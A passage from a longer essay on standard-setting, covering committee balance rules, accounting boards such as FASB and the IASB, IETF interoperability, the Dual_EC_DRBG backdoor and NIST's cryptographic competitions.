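The NSA dropped the weaker versions in 2017, but the proposal still didn't get the majority it needed, and the committee abandoned it in 2018. OOXML's sponsor had business partners in many countries who could join their national committees. The NSA had fewer such allies, and its main opponents were cryptographers who already belonged to the delegations. To block the proposal, the cryptographers had to persuade only slightly more than a third of the participating members.

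Nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions of either cipher, so the objectors were judging how far to trust the designer. That can be a sensible response to an uncertain risk, but the ballots could not show whether they were right. The rejection also did not apply to all of ISO. Later in 2018, ISO published both ciphers in a different group's standards for radio-frequency identification tags. A sponsor that loses in one committee may therefore succeed in another with different voters.

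### When a government pays

Governments commonly send their own engineers to standards bodies, pay the travel costs of other participants and sometimes subsidise companies that lead a committee. China, the European Union and the United States each published a strategy between 2021 and 2023 that called for a stronger role in international standards. Public money can also pay for academics, consumer representatives and others without company funding, who would otherwise be absent.

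A government's support becomes a problem for the same reasons as a company's. Delegates may vote as instructed without giving technical reasons, or may not disclose who is paying them. SESEC and others have counted the delegates and leadership posts from each country, but nobody can tell from those counts whether either is happening. Whether the sponsor is an American intelligence agency, a Chinese ministry or a European one, its role should be public and its delegates should answer objections with evidence that others can check.

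### The one-third limit

American standards bodies that want their work to count as national standards follow rules set by ANSI. Anyone directly and materially affected by a standard may take part, without paying unreasonable fees or having to join the organisation. The body must consider written objections, tell objectors what it decided and why, and offer them an appeal. Federal policy also favours standards from bodies with open, balanced procedures when agencies need a technical standard.

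To balance a committee, a standards body sorts its members into interest categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest. Under ANSI's benchmark, no category should hold more than one-third of the seats on the voting committee for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards. A body that misses the benchmark must try to recruit members from the categories it lacks. ANSI also forbids any category, person or organisation to dominate the process, but the body has to test for this only if an affected party complains in writing.

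The limit works well with a two-thirds vote, which ANSI gives as an example of how to show consensus. On a committee of twelve with four producers, a standard needs eight votes to pass. The producers cannot approve one alone or block one that the other eight members support.

Members may not represent the interests of the category they are counted in. Suppose a committee has four members in each category, but one of the users works for a subsidiary of a producer, and two of the general-interest members are consultants who earn most of their income from producers.

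| Category | Seats | Members who depend on a producer |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 4 | 4 |
| Users | 4 | 1 |
| General interest | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The committee meets the one-third limit on paper, but producers pay seven of its twelve members. If those seven vote together, they can block any standard, and they need only one more vote to approve their own.

Something similar happened at ASME. Hardin worked for an insurance company and James for the manufacturer M&M, so a count by category would have put them in different groups. But the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in the insurer and bought M&M within a year of the two men's meeting.

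A standards body could make the count more accurate by asking members to name their ultimate parent company and main clients. It could then count companies under common ownership as one, and count consultants with the clients who provide most of their income. Someone would have to check the answers, since the public records often leave out these details. The count would also miss a company whose employees sit in several national delegations, unless the body compared the delegations.

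Even with better records of who pays whom, readers could not tell which experts share an outlook, so a perfectly balanced committee can still have few independent opinions.

### Do balance rules change decisions?

The make-up of a group can change its decision. One of NFPA's expert panels, which drew their members from manufacturers, contractors, unions, users and testing laboratories, approved the plastic tubing. Five months later, a meeting full of the steel companies' recruits rejected the same proposal. According to The Register, observers had expected OOXML to lose in Sweden until Microsoft's supporters arrived.

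Neither case tests a category limit. The panel also differed from the meeting in size, expertise and the time it had to study the proposal, any of which could explain its different decision. A limit would not have stopped Hardin, because he wrote his answer without a committee vote.

No study seems to compare the accident records of products built to standards from balanced and unbalanced committees. ANSI's two benchmarks do not provide a fair comparison, because the stricter one applies only to safety standards, which differ from other standards in many ways. Researchers would do better to find committees whose balance changed between two editions of the same standard. They could then check whether the committee tightened or loosened its safety limits, and whether later failure rates were closer to what the new edition implied.

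## Do small professional boards resist pressure better?

Balance rules and voting thresholds are designed for committees where many members work for someone with a stake in the result. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) was designed to remove that stake. It began work in 1973 with full-time, salaried members who gave up their previous jobs to join. Trustees choose every member, so nobody can pack the board by signing up recruits. A company that wants a different standard has to write to the board, lobby politicians, or hope that the trustees appoint people who already agree with it.

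### How the boards work

FASB's members and the IASB's full-time members must cut their ties with former employers. Both boards debate technical questions in public and publish drafts for comment. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), the IASB normally allows at least 120 days for comments on a draft standard and posts the letters online. It is supposed to judge the letters by their analysis and evidence, much as Resnick wants IETF chairs to judge objections. It also has to seek out the views of investors, who tend to write fewer letters than other groups.

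Four of FASB's seven members can approve a standard. When the trustees temporarily cut the board to five in 2008, they considered requiring a larger majority but decided against it, according to *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008). The IASB needs nine votes if it has 14 members and eight if it has 13 or fewer. An abstention counts as a vote against. The IASB is shrinking to 10 members, so the same rule would soon make its standards much easier to block:

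| Members | Votes needed | Share of the board | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 64% | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 67% | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 3 |

The trustees may change the threshold when they amend the foundation's constitution for the smaller board. If they don't, three members could block a bad new standard or the correction of an existing one.

IASB members may discuss technical matters in private only in groups too small to block a standard. On the current board of 14, that means at most five people.

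A member who votes against an IASB standard must explain why, and the foundation publishes the explanation with the board's reasons. Members cannot dissent from one part of a standard and vote for the rest. They are supposed to ask whether the standard as a whole would improve financial reporting, and the handbook calls the hurdle to dissenting "deliberately high". A published dissent is therefore a fairly strong sign of disagreement, but a unanimous vote doesn't mean that every member agreed with every part of the standard.

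### Who pays for the boards?

FASB used to depend on donations and sales of its publications. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a levy to fund it, which companies with publicly traded securities have to pay even if they dislike a standard.

The SEC reviews the levy every year, so FASB now depends on a government agency instead of donors. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the SEC cut the American audit regulator's 2026 budget by 9.4% and, about two months later, approved the levy as consistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Some observers suspected that the SEC made the cut to weaken enforcement. Its review of the levy could give it similar power over FASB.

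The IASB has no power to tax. It received £28.3 million in 2025, according to the IFRS Foundation's accounts. Contributions from individual countries and regions made up 48%, licences and other earned revenue 43%, and companies and other donors 9%. The board ran a deficit of £1.4 million. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reports that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the board's standards help to pay for them, and that some have recently reduced or ended their contributions.

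In November 2025, the foundation's managing director expected it to lose £5 million that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025). It ended the year with a £1.3 million surplus because it received some 2024 contributions late, cut staff costs by 15% and postponed some spending. The foundation still ranked funding as its greatest risk. It wants existing contributors to raise their payments in line with inflation and other countries to start paying.

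The decision to shrink the IASB came from the same cost review. The smaller size alone may not do much harm, judging by the effective number of experts. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, 14 members are equivalent to about 2.9 independent experts and 10 members to 2.7. But if the trustees chose 10 members who were more alike, with a correlation of 0.5, the board would be equivalent to only 1.8.

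### Stock options: a retreat and a return

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Under American rules from 1972, a company usually recorded a cost only if that price was below the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company granted a million options to buy shares at $20 when the shares were trading at $20. It would record no cost, even if the options were worth $8 each and the employees had in effect received $8 million in pay.

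In 1993, FASB proposed that companies deduct the estimated value of options from their profits. Technology companies, large audit firms and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all opposed this. In May 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the idea. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard.

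FASB retreated in its 1995 standard, which encouraged companies to deduct the cost of employee stock options from profit but let them disclose it in a footnote instead. Nearly all of them chose the footnote. The board acknowledged in writing that it had accepted this to end a divisive dispute and did not think it the best accounting. Two of the seven members, John Foster and James Leisenring, dissented because they wanted the deduction to be mandatory.

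The opponents' one good technical argument was that employee options are hard to value, because employees cannot sell them and may lose them by leaving. But recording no expense treated the options as worth zero, which was almost always further from the truth than an estimate would have been. Careful investors could at least find the figure in the footnote. Even so, the board's retreat is hard to defend on the merits, and the board did not try to defend it that way.

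The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom weakened political opposition to deducting the cost of stock options from profits. Hundreds of companies began to do so voluntarily, and the IASB required it in February 2004. That July, the House of Representatives still voted 312 to 111 to limit the deduction to options held by a company's five top executives, but the Senate never took up the bill. FASB voted unanimously in December to require the deduction.

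The scandals explain FASB's return at least as well as the levy it had gained since its retreat. The IASB had no levy and acted first, and in 1994 the main threat to FASB had been to its authority rather than its income.

### October 2008: a change without consultation

Fair value is the price an asset would sell for today, or an estimate of that price if there is no active market. Under the IASB's rules in 2008, banks had to show assets they held for trading at fair value and count any fall as a loss. They could not move an asset out of the trading category to avoid this. American rules allowed such a move in rare circumstances.

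As prices collapsed that autumn, European banks and governments complained that American banks had an advantage. The European Commission prepared to override part of the standard in EU law. On 13 October, the IASB gave in and let banks reclassify some assets. Its trustees had agreed to suspend the usual procedure, so there was no public consultation. The Commission put the change into EU law two days later.

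Banks could also backdate the move to 1 July if they made it by the end of October. Suppose a bank held two bonds, each worth 100 on 1 July. By October, one had fallen to 70 and the other had risen to 105. The bank could reclassify only the first, avoid showing the loss of 30, and still report the gain of 5. Deutsche Bank avoided about €845 million in write-downs in the third quarter and reported a small pre-tax profit instead of a loss.

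There was a reasonable case for allowing some reclassification. Prices in a panic can fall well below what an asset will eventually pay, and the United States already had a similar option. The backdating is much harder to justify, because it let banks choose after seeing which assets had lost value. Eleven of the 13 board members approved the change. The two dissenters, including Leisenring, who had moved from FASB to the IASB, argued that the change did not really match American practice, since the rules for later write-downs still differed.

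Under its current handbook, the IASB cannot skip consultation, and it needs the approval of at least 75% of the trustees to allow less than 30 days for comments. These rules would have slowed the change but left the main source of pressure in place. The EU could reject the standard, much as a manufacturer can refuse to use one.

A levy would probably not have helped either. In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB, which is funded by a levy, to relax its fair-value guidance or have Congress do it. FASB relaxed the guidance three weeks later, after about two weeks of public comment.

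### Goodwill: a bargain over mergers

When one company buys another, it often pays more than the value of the other's separate assets minus its debts. Accountants call the difference goodwill. If a company pays $100 million for a business with net assets of $60 million, it records $40 million of goodwill.

Before 2001, American companies had to write off goodwill over up to 40 years, which reduced their reported profits. In some mergers they could avoid this by "pooling", or adding the two companies' accounts together without recording any goodwill. In 1999, FASB proposed to abolish pooling and limit the write-off period to 20 years. Companies that grew by buying others objected, and members of Congress supported them.

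FASB abolished pooling in 2001, but it also ended the gradual write-off of goodwill. Companies instead had to test goodwill every year, and they wrote it down only if its value had fallen. Allen and Ramanna (2013) note in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch enthusiastically supported the new approach. Investment banks earn fees from mergers, and the new rule made mergers look better in the accounts. In earlier work, Ramanna used data on political donations to link companies that wanted to keep pooling with the members of Congress who pressed FASB.

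A gradual write-off is arbitrary because nobody knows how long goodwill lasts, and many analysts ignored the write-offs. A test could give investors more information if it worked, but it depends on managers' own forecasts. A more basic flaw is that the test can miss a loss when the purchased business is merged into a division worth more than its book value. Suppose a company's division has a book value of $100 million but is worth $150 million. The company buys the business described above for $100 million and merges it into the division, so the combined unit has a book value of $200 million and is worth $250 million. If the purchased business then loses $40 million of its value, the unit is still worth $210 million. That exceeds the book value, so the company writes off nothing, even though the goodwill it paid for is gone.

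The IASB adopted a similar approach in 2004. Three members, including Leisenring, dissented because they thought the test was too weak. One of them, Geoffrey Whittington, described this "shielding" problem. In 2020, the IASB acknowledged the problem but could not find a much better test at a reasonable cost. Eight of its 14 members still preferred testing to a gradual write-off. FASB spent several years considering a return to gradual write-offs but dropped the project in 2022.

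Pressure seems to have affected the bargain, but that doesn't make the result wrong. Abolishing pooling stopped companies from choosing how to present similar mergers. There is a respectable argument for the remaining rule, but the rule works poorly, and experts with no obvious stake still disagree about whether the alternative would be better.

### Do members' old jobs affect their standards?

The three episodes were unusually public. Allen and Ramanna looked for less public influences in 149 draft standards that FASB proposed between 1973 and 2007. They collected the backgrounds of the 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in that period, and tested whether the mix of people in office predicted what kind of standard the board proposed.

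They judged each draft by its effect on relevance and reliability, two qualities that FASB considered fundamental. Information is relevant if it helps people make decisions, and reliable if they can depend on it. The two can conflict. The price a company paid for a building in 1980 is easy to verify but is a poor guide to what the building is worth now. An estimate of its current value is more useful but easier to manipulate.

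The evidence came from 908 comment letters by the largest audit firms. A letter that complained of reduced reliability got a score based on how early the complaint appeared:

score = 1 − (words before the first complaint) / (words in the whole letter)

A complaint 200 words into a 2,000-word letter scores 0.9, and a letter with no complaint scores 0. Allen and Ramanna scored claims of increased relevance in the same way. This table shows how much the average score changed when each characteristic of the people in office rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation over the period:

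| Characteristic | Complaints of reduced reliability | Claims of increased relevance | Still significant with all characteristics included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB members from financial services | +74% | +73% | Yes |
| SEC commissioners from financial services | +49% | No clear effect | Yes, for reliability |
| FASB members' average time in office | +30% | No clear effect | No |
| SEC commissioners' average time in office | +38% | No clear effect | No |
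| FASB members who gave to the Democratic Party | −64% | −65% | No |
| FASB members from audit firms | No clear effect | No clear effect | No |

Board members who had worked in investment banking or investment management were associated with drafts that favoured relevance over reliability, partly because these drafts used fair value more often.

The percentages look large because most letters scored zero. The average reliability score was only 0.07, so a 74% rise adds about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly a quarter of the standard deviation between letters.

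Timing is a bigger problem. FASB had no members from financial services until the 1990s, and by 2007 they held two of its seven seats. Anything else that grew over those years, such as the financial industry itself, would produce a similar pattern. Allen and Ramanna removed each FASB member in turn and found that no single person was responsible for the result, but this does not rule out a trend that affected everyone.

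They also had two experienced research assistants, who did not know the purpose of the study, rate the drafts. The ratings again pointed to financial services. This check is only partly independent, because the rating instructions relied on whether a draft used fair value.

About 40% of FASB members had come straight from audit firms, but their share of the board did not predict how its drafts turned out. This gives some reason to doubt that the audit profession controls FASB, but the result is fragile. Leaving out either of two particular members sometimes produced the expected link, in which more auditors on the board meant fewer complaints about reliability.

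### Less like their sponsors, more like one another

For much of FASB's history, organisations representing auditors, companies and investors elected the trustees, who chose the board. If the board served these sponsors, its members would have voted as the sponsors wanted. *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014) tested this by comparing 762 votes on 152 standards with the positions the sponsors took in their comment letters.

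Members chosen after the mid-1980s voted less like their sponsors than earlier members had, and more like one another. A later version of the paper, *Ideological diversity in standard setting* (Chakravarthy 2018), traces the decline in voting like sponsors mainly to members who had been auditors or had prepared company accounts. These members had the most obvious ties to an interested group, so the finding suggests that the board is independent of its sponsors.

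The growing similarity of board members is less reassuring. Chakravarthy connects it to FASB's conceptual framework, a set of basic principles that the board completed in 1985. In the framework, the board had to address an old disagreement over whether to measure profit by the change in the value of what a company owns and owes, or by matching each year's revenue with the costs of earning it. Most people at the time thought the framework leaned only slightly towards the first view, which was unpopular. An audit firm's letter cited a survey in which respondents preferred the second view by more than 11 to 1.

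FASB later wrote that the framework had left "no doubt" that it endorsed the first view. Chakravarthy argues that a small initial tilt reinforced itself, because each standard based on one reading made the next easier to write in the same way, and the trustees came to appoint people who shared that reading. Ten people who had signed sponsors' letters later joined the board. Even before joining, those appointed after the framework were more favourable to FASB's proposals than other signatories were, which suggests that they did not just change their minds once they joined.

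Ten people is a small sample, and only the trustees know how they choose members. The members may have agreed because they had learned from experience or because their view had the better arguments. But capture through a shared outlook would produce the same pattern.

In *How does the FASB make decisions*, Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018) are more sceptical that members follow a fixed outlook. They studied 211 standards issued between 1973 and 2014 and found some link between members' backgrounds and their reasons for dissenting. But members' backgrounds could not fully explain their positions on fair value, which depended on the particular standard.

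### Who writes to the board, and does it work?

At least one large audit firm wrote to FASB about 157 of the 163 standards that Allen and Ramanna considered. These letters are useful evidence about a draft, but the firms have their own interests. An auditor may be sued over an estimate that turns out to be wrong, so it has reason to worry more about reliability than relevance.

Companies' comments on a proposed standard also depend on how it would affect them. In an early study, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman examined a 1970s proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Company size best explained who supported it. Large companies were more willing to accept a rule that lowered their reported profits, perhaps because high profits attracted unwelcome attention from politicians.

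Researchers have often compared letters to a board with the changes that followed, but it is difficult to measure lobbying success this way. A company will look influential if it asks for something the board had already planned, while the comparison will miss a company that got its way before the draft appeared and so had no reason to write. It would be most useful to compare the final standard with what the board intended before anyone lobbied it, but there is seldom a record of that.

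Outside groups can influence a board early, when it is choosing its projects. Jiang and colleagues found that the SEC, the American accountants' institute and the large audit firms most often brought issues to FASB's attention. In a 1993 letter, FASB wrote that the idea for its new way of asking for views on possible projects had come from talks with the major audit firms and a Business Roundtable task force. The chair later gained sole control of the agenda, but since 2013 the whole board has decided it by majority vote in public, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

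### Thin political markets

Political economists usually explain capture by saying that a rule gives a few companies a large gain and everyone else a small loss. The losers know they are losing, but none of them loses enough to organise. Ramanna (2017), in *Thin Political Markets in Accounting and Beyond*, thinks accounting has a different problem, which he calls a thin political market. The companies with the strongest commercial interest also have experience that the board needs, and the public gives the rules so little attention that hardly anyone takes part on its behalf.

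To know whether the goodwill test works, for example, the board has to ask how companies forecast the value of their divisions. Most of the people who can answer are managers who benefit from a flexible test, or those managers' auditors and bankers. Millions of savers own shares in these companies, but few of them have heard of the test. Ramanna (2015) argues in *Thin Political Markets* that managers are therefore "largely unopposed" and can shape the rules to suit themselves. He looks to business leaders for the remedy, since few other people know enough to provide one.

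The theory has several difficulties. Some powerful outsiders, including pension funds and investment managers, understand accounts well and can afford to lobby. Companies also disagree with one another. Chakravarthy found that FASB moved away from its sponsors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers face no opposition. But managers and their auditors were not the only interested group, and the financial industry liked many of the fair-value standards.

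Public attention does not reliably help, either. The 1994 stock-option dispute was one of the most public in the history of accounting, with rallies in California and a Senate vote, and it ended with FASB adopting a standard it did not believe in. When ministers and heads of government took an interest in fair value in 2008, the IASB dropped its consultation. Attention was more helpful in 2002, when scandals had angered investors. Its effect seems to depend on whether the people the standard should serve are among those watching.

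Many of those people are dissatisfied. In Stanford Law School's *SEC Panel Advances Plan to Force Investor Focus on Rulemaker*, Colleen Honigsberg, a professor there, said investors increasingly felt that FASB "does not prioritize the interests of investors". The SEC's investor panel voted to ask for closer oversight, which would strengthen the group that Ramanna considers absent but also give the SEC more influence over a board whose levy it already reviews.

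It is also hard to prove that a thin market has produced a bad standard. In 2010, FASB replaced "reliability" in its framework with "representational faithfulness", which means that accounts should depict what they claim to depict. Critics had accused the board of making accounts less reliable. Allen and Ramanna report that some members replied that people had misunderstood reliability to mean that others could verify a figure. Both accounts are plausible, but the board had changed the criterion that critics were using to judge it.

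### Looking back at a standard

The IASB must review every new standard and major amendment once companies have used it for some time, normally starting within five years of it taking effect. The board asks the public how the standard is working and looks at research. It then considers whether the benefits are much lower, or the costs much higher, than it expected.

These post-implementation reviews require the board to revisit its predictions, which few standards bodies do. But the handbook does not require the board to quantify a standard's overall effects in advance. If the board predicted only that investors would get "better" information, it has a lot of freedom to decide later whether they did. The board also reviews its own work, and the trustees' oversight committee checks the procedure but has no say over the technical conclusions.

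Reviews can be slow. The IASB's hedge accounting rules, which cover how companies report contracts that protect them against changes in prices or interest rates, took effect in 2018. The board decided to begin reviewing them in December 2025, according to a meeting summary from the IFRS Foundation. In a 2014 and 2015 review of its goodwill rules, the IASB heard that companies were writing goodwill down too late. Nine years later, it published a draft that added disclosures but kept the impairment test.

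### Do dissenters turn out to be right?

Published dissents are another way to check a board, because they record what a minority expected before anyone knew the outcome. Some look impressive in hindsight. FASB adopted Foster and Leisenring's position on stock options nine years after they dissented, and the IASB eventually acknowledged the weakness Whittington had seen in the goodwill test.

These are selected examples, however, and no study seems to have measured how often dissents predict later revisions. *Saying No in Standard Setting* found that more than half of the 163 standards FASB issued between 1973 and 2007 had at least one dissent, and with so many, some were bound to prove correct. It also found that former auditors dissented less than academics and people who had prepared company accounts.

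A proper test would compare how often FASB later made major changes to standards with a dissent and to standards without one. Suppose it changed 40 of 85 with a dissent and 35 of 78 without. The rates would be 47% and 45%, so a dissent would be almost no help in predicting major changes. Researchers would also have to check whether the board changed what the dissenter had criticised, and whether it did so because of evidence or because its membership had changed.

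Chakravarthy found that in all but one of the dissents on fair-value standards from 1996 to 2007, board members explicitly wanted more fair value, and in none did they want less. If the board later moved further in that direction, the dissenters would look like good forecasters, when they might just have been slightly ahead of colleagues who shared their views. Anyone who thought the board was already going too far would have found no dissent to cite.

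## What tests a standard against facts instead of agreement?

An accounting board can wait years to learn how a standard is working, and its members may still disagree about what the results mean. Engineers who write network protocols find out much sooner, because they can test whether two computers exchange data. Other fields have ways to check a standard, or the people who write it, against something other than the committee's opinion.

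### Two programs from one text

David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the IETF's approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". The formal rules require less running code than this suggests, since a specification can normally become a Proposed Standard, the first stage, without any implementation.

The next level, Internet Standard, is more demanding. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) requires at least two independent implementations that work together, are widely deployed and have run successfully. The text must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make implementation much more complicated. If the technology is patented, the IETF also requires evidence that at least two parties have separately obtained licences. The whole IETF then has at least four weeks to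 comment.

Most specifications never advance beyond Proposed Standard, so the market, rather than the IETF, tests them. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft that would replace these rules and several related ones with a single document.

The implementations have to be independent because a programmer who helped write a specification knows what it was supposed to mean. Suppose a specification requires a program to send the length of each message without defining whether that length includes a four-byte header. One team counts the header and another leaves it out. Each program works with copies of itself, but the two programs misread each other's messages from the first test. The specification's writers can then correct the text.

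Independent teams can still make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate programs from one specification and ran a million tests on each. Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have with independent errors. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, much as experts with similar training do.

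Interoperability is also weak evidence that a protocol is fair or secure. Encrypted Media Extensions worked in all the major browsers, but that did not resolve the complaint that companies could sue security researchers. A protocol that lets a third party read every message will pass an interoperability test as easily as a secure one.

### A generator with a possible back door

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator mentioned earlier, shows how much such a test can miss. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so software expands a small amount of true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA supplied, does this with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve.

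The program keeps a secret number, s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the new point's x-coordinate. It then multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. An outsider who sees the output can't feasibly work back to s. But whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct the point sQ from the output and calculate:

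d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number, so one output is enough to predict all the later ones. The program withholds 16 bits of each output, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how they and others tested this attack on real software. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d for the original points, so the researchers substituted points for which they knew it. With 16 processors, they broke a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in at most about 2.4 seconds. Most of the other attacks took between one and three hours.

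More than 50 certified software modules included the algorithm, according to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The algorithm therefore had plenty of running code, and a back door would not have stopped that code from working. Certification did not guarantee that the code ran, either, since Bernstein and colleagues found that one certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used library, failed its own self-test whenever someone switched the algorithm on.

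### How it became a standard

In 2003, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC was far along in drafting a random-number standard that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on the draft approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on a draft from X9, an American standards group for the financial industry. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG, and so did the standard that ISO published in 2005. NIST published its own version in June 2006.

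By then, people inside the standards process had noticed the problem. In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote its standard, asked a colleague where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. That private key would open the back door. He also said the NSA had rejected a safer way to generate Q and had not let him discuss that method publicly. In 2005, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to X9.

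Outside cryptographers found a different flaw. Kristian Gjøsteen showed in March 2006 that the output was slightly biased, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack in May. The bias violated NIST's own requirements for such generators. NIST could have removed the bias by having the program discard more of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical, but it left the algorithm unchanged.

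Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, after both standards had appeared. NIST told one critic it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. Its standard explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and users who did so could not get certification.

### Why the warnings failed

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives several reasons why NIST standardised Dual EC DRBG. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The small group of editors ignored or played down outside criticism. The algorithm had a champion in the group, and some organisations had already built products with it. In one draft, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked someone from the NSA, among others, to check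 his text.

Everyone who deferred to the NSA on elliptic curves was in effect repeating one judgement. Few outsiders could add their own, because X9's drafts were not public and American government employees did most of the work, as Kelsey said in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a talk he gave after the scandal.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel that reviewed NIST's process, thought that standards committees often accept a strong-willed member's proposal if it seems harmless. He also reported that a NIST employee had come to think the agency was mistaken in trying to judge whether a back door existed. The employee thought NIST should instead have decided whether a standard should contain any algorithm in which a back door was possible, which it could have done without forming an opinion of the NSA.

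Newspaper reports, rather than the technical facts, led to the withdrawal of Dual_EC_DRBG. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the algorithm. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the algorithm the default in BSAFE. The same month, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, the committee responsible for the international version, published *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013).

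NIST dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance in April 2014 (NIST, 2014) and completed the revision in 2015. ISO took much longer, publishing its next full edition in February 2025. A proof of that edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Random bit generation* (2024), lists the algorithm's removal among its main changes.

NIST now names NSA employees as co-authors when they help write a document, answers public comments in public, and requires public analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought such procedural changes might help but were mostly not enough. He put more weight on hiring cryptographers who could disagree with the NSA.

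### Inviting people to break things

NIST had already used a better process to choose an encryption standard. In 1997, it invited cryptographers from anywhere in the world to submit designs and attack one another's. In 2000, it chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, from 15 candidates. The resulting standard, AES, is still in use. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended open competitions where appropriate.

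NIST began a similar process in 2016 for cryptographic methods that should resist attacks by quantum computers, and 69 complete submissions entered the first round. Each team had to publish its full design, working code and a claim about how much computing an attacker would need to break it. Researchers then had years to prove the claims wrong, and could build their reputations by doing so.

Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, was one of three signature schemes to reach the final round. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens showed how to recover its secret key. His attack guesses correctly about once in 15 tries, and each guess takes about three and a half hours to test, so it succeeds after 53 hours on average.

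He ran the attack on the lowest security level of the second-round version. Breaking the final version would take an estimated 256 times as much work, which is about a year and a half on the same laptop or a weekend on 256 of them. The higher security levels were still impractical to break, but they were much weaker than known attacks had suggested.

SIKE got further than Rainbow. When NIST chose its first four algorithms in July 2022, it kept SIKE and three others for a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Belgium broke it. Breaking the version with the lowest security level took about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. They also solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in six minutes, according to Computing's *Post-quantum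 cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*.

Their attack used a theorem the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997. For more than a decade, the people who designed and reviewed this kind of encryption had not seen how it applied. SIKE had also worked in running code when Google and Cloudflare tested it in real browser connections in 2019. They had used it in a hybrid with an elliptic curve, the combination at issue in the later dispute over TLS, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

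NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM, in August 2024. In March 2025, it chose HQC, one of SIKE's fourth-round rivals, as a backup to ML-KEM based on different mathematics. It planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. NIST is also running a separate contest for more signature schemes, which began with 40 candidates in 2023 and had 14 left by October 2024.

### What the attacks don't decide

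Surviving a competition is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein counted a submission as broken if its smallest version turned out to be easier to attack than the target security level allowed. By his count, 33 of the 69 submissions were broken. Of the 48 still unbroken at the end of the first round, 12 were broken later. Of the 28 that NIST picked for the second round, 10 were broken.

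| Group of submissions | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Picked by NIST for the second round | 10 of 28 | 36% |

NIST's picks therefore failed more often than the first-round survivors as a whole. This doesn't prove that NIST chose badly, since its picks attracted more attacks and it was also looking for speed and variety. Bernstein had a stake in the comparison because he had helped design several submissions, but anyone can check the published attacks he counted.

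Attacks can eliminate a candidate, but the agency still has to choose among the rest, and reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh security, speed and patents. In 2000, NIST judged that Serpent, another finalist, had a larger security margin than Rijndael, but chose Rijndael, which was faster on most systems. NIST also told its reviewers that it had adopted one method of using AES largely because other submissions, though probably more robust, were patented.

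NIST also decides what counts as a break. An earlier attack by Beullens had made the smallest version of Rainbow about a million times easier to break, but Rainbow's designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements. The agency can also propose changes to a winning algorithm. In 2013, it suggested lowering some security levels of Keccak, which had won a competition for a new hash function, but backed down after cryptographers objected.

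An agency could limit this discretion by publishing, before the first attack, how it will measure security and how much speed it would give up for more security. Outsiders could then tell whether it had followed its own criteria, even if they disagreed with them.

### Testing the experts instead

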